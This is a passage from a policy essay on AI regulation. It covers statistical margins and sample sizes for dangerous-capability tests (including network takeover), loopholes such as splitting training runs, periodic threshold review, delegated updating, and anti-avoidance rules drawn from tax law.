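> 4. Ten of the tasks require the system to take control of a defended network. If it succeeds at any of them, or the assessor cannot rule out that it could, nobody may use it until the state has approved its safeguards.

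The margin in clause 2 allows for chance. Each test consists of 1,200 attempts. If the system succeeds in about half of them and the attempts are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200) ≈ 0.020,

or two percentage points. With a margin of three points, about 7% of harmless updates would trigger a full test by luck, compared with less than 1% for a margin of five. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real error would be larger.

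Reviewers should then look for loopholes in the new version. A developer could use a model for months of internal research on a sealed network and call the work test preparation. A log of computing jobs would help expose that. Developers also adjust a system's instructions often, so clause 2 would be expensive and would delay urgent security fixes. An exception for urgent fixes would prevent that delay, but it would also tempt developers to describe other changes as urgent.

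The test would also miss rare successes. If a system takes over each network in one of every 1,000 attempts, there is an 82% chance that all 200 of the assessor's attempts would fail. A criminal who made 2,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Making more attempts during the test would reduce this error but cost more.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that clever AI systems will be good at finding the gaps that remain in a rule. Legislators could ask several AI models for the cheapest ways to comply with a draft. Companies can do this too, and they have little reason to tell legislators about the best loopholes they find. Publishing a review may also show companies loopholes they had missed. Reviewers could keep a loophole confidential until the legislature had closed it. However, every fix makes the rule longer and gives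 lawyers more wording to dispute.

### Scheduled review and delegated updating

LawAI, commenting on a draft report on frontier AI policy in California, warned that any threshold will inevitably become obsolete. Casper and colleagues recommend revising thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. California's yearly review can only produce recommendations, which achieve nothing if the legislature ignores them. A stronger law would lower the threshold by a fixed amount each year unless officials published a reason not to.

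Frequent reviews give lobbyists more chances to weaken a rule. They also make planning harder for honest companies, since a developer preparing a training run a year ahead needs to know which duties will apply. Officials could apply each change only to runs that start after publication, but a company that expected a stricter rule might then start its run early.

Under *delegated updating*, the legislature sets the duty and its purpose, and an agency can change the definitions without a new law. This is faster, but it lets unelected officials decide whom the law covers, and a captured agency could weaken a definition with little public attention. The legislature could allow the agency to tighten definitions alone but require a vote to loosen them. Honest companies might then have to follow an unnecessarily strict definition for years.

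### Anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities have long faced people who follow every word of a rule to defeat its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She moved the shares into a new company, dissolved it within days and claimed a tax exemption for corporate reorganisations. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that she owed the tax because, although she had done what the statute described, the new company had served no business purpose.

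An *anti-avoidance rule* tells officials to disregard steps taken only, or mainly, to escape a duty. Since 2010, US tax law has required that, where such a rule is relevant, a transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. An AI law could adopt a similar test. If a developer split one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each below the compute threshold, the regulator would count their combined compute. The rule would not cover a company that stayed below the threshold because it had found a way to train with less compute, so the threshold would still need updating.

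Officials can sometimes get a similar result by interpreting an ordinary rule in light of its purpose. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recommends this for the EU's duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

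The main objection to anti-avoidance rules is that honest companies cannot be sure what is legal. A developer may distil a large model into a small one to save money, and then have to persuade officials that it was not trying to avoid a duty. A dishonest developer can have its lawyers record a commercial reason for every step, and regulators would often need internal messages or a whistleblower to show the real reason.

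Narrow rules cause less uncertainty than broad ones. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the law specifically forbids customers from splitting a deposit to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise ban splitting a training run to avoid a regulatory threshold. However, a narrow ban covers only tricks that somebody has foreseen.

Britain's general anti-avoidance rule for tax covers unforeseen schemes, but only those that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must also consult an independent panel before applying it. An AI regulator could adopt the same safeguards and give companies binding answers in advance. The first time it applied the rule to a new kind of arrangement, it could impose the avoided duty without a fine. This would protect companies that had made an honest mistake, but it would also let companies use each new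 scheme once without being fined.
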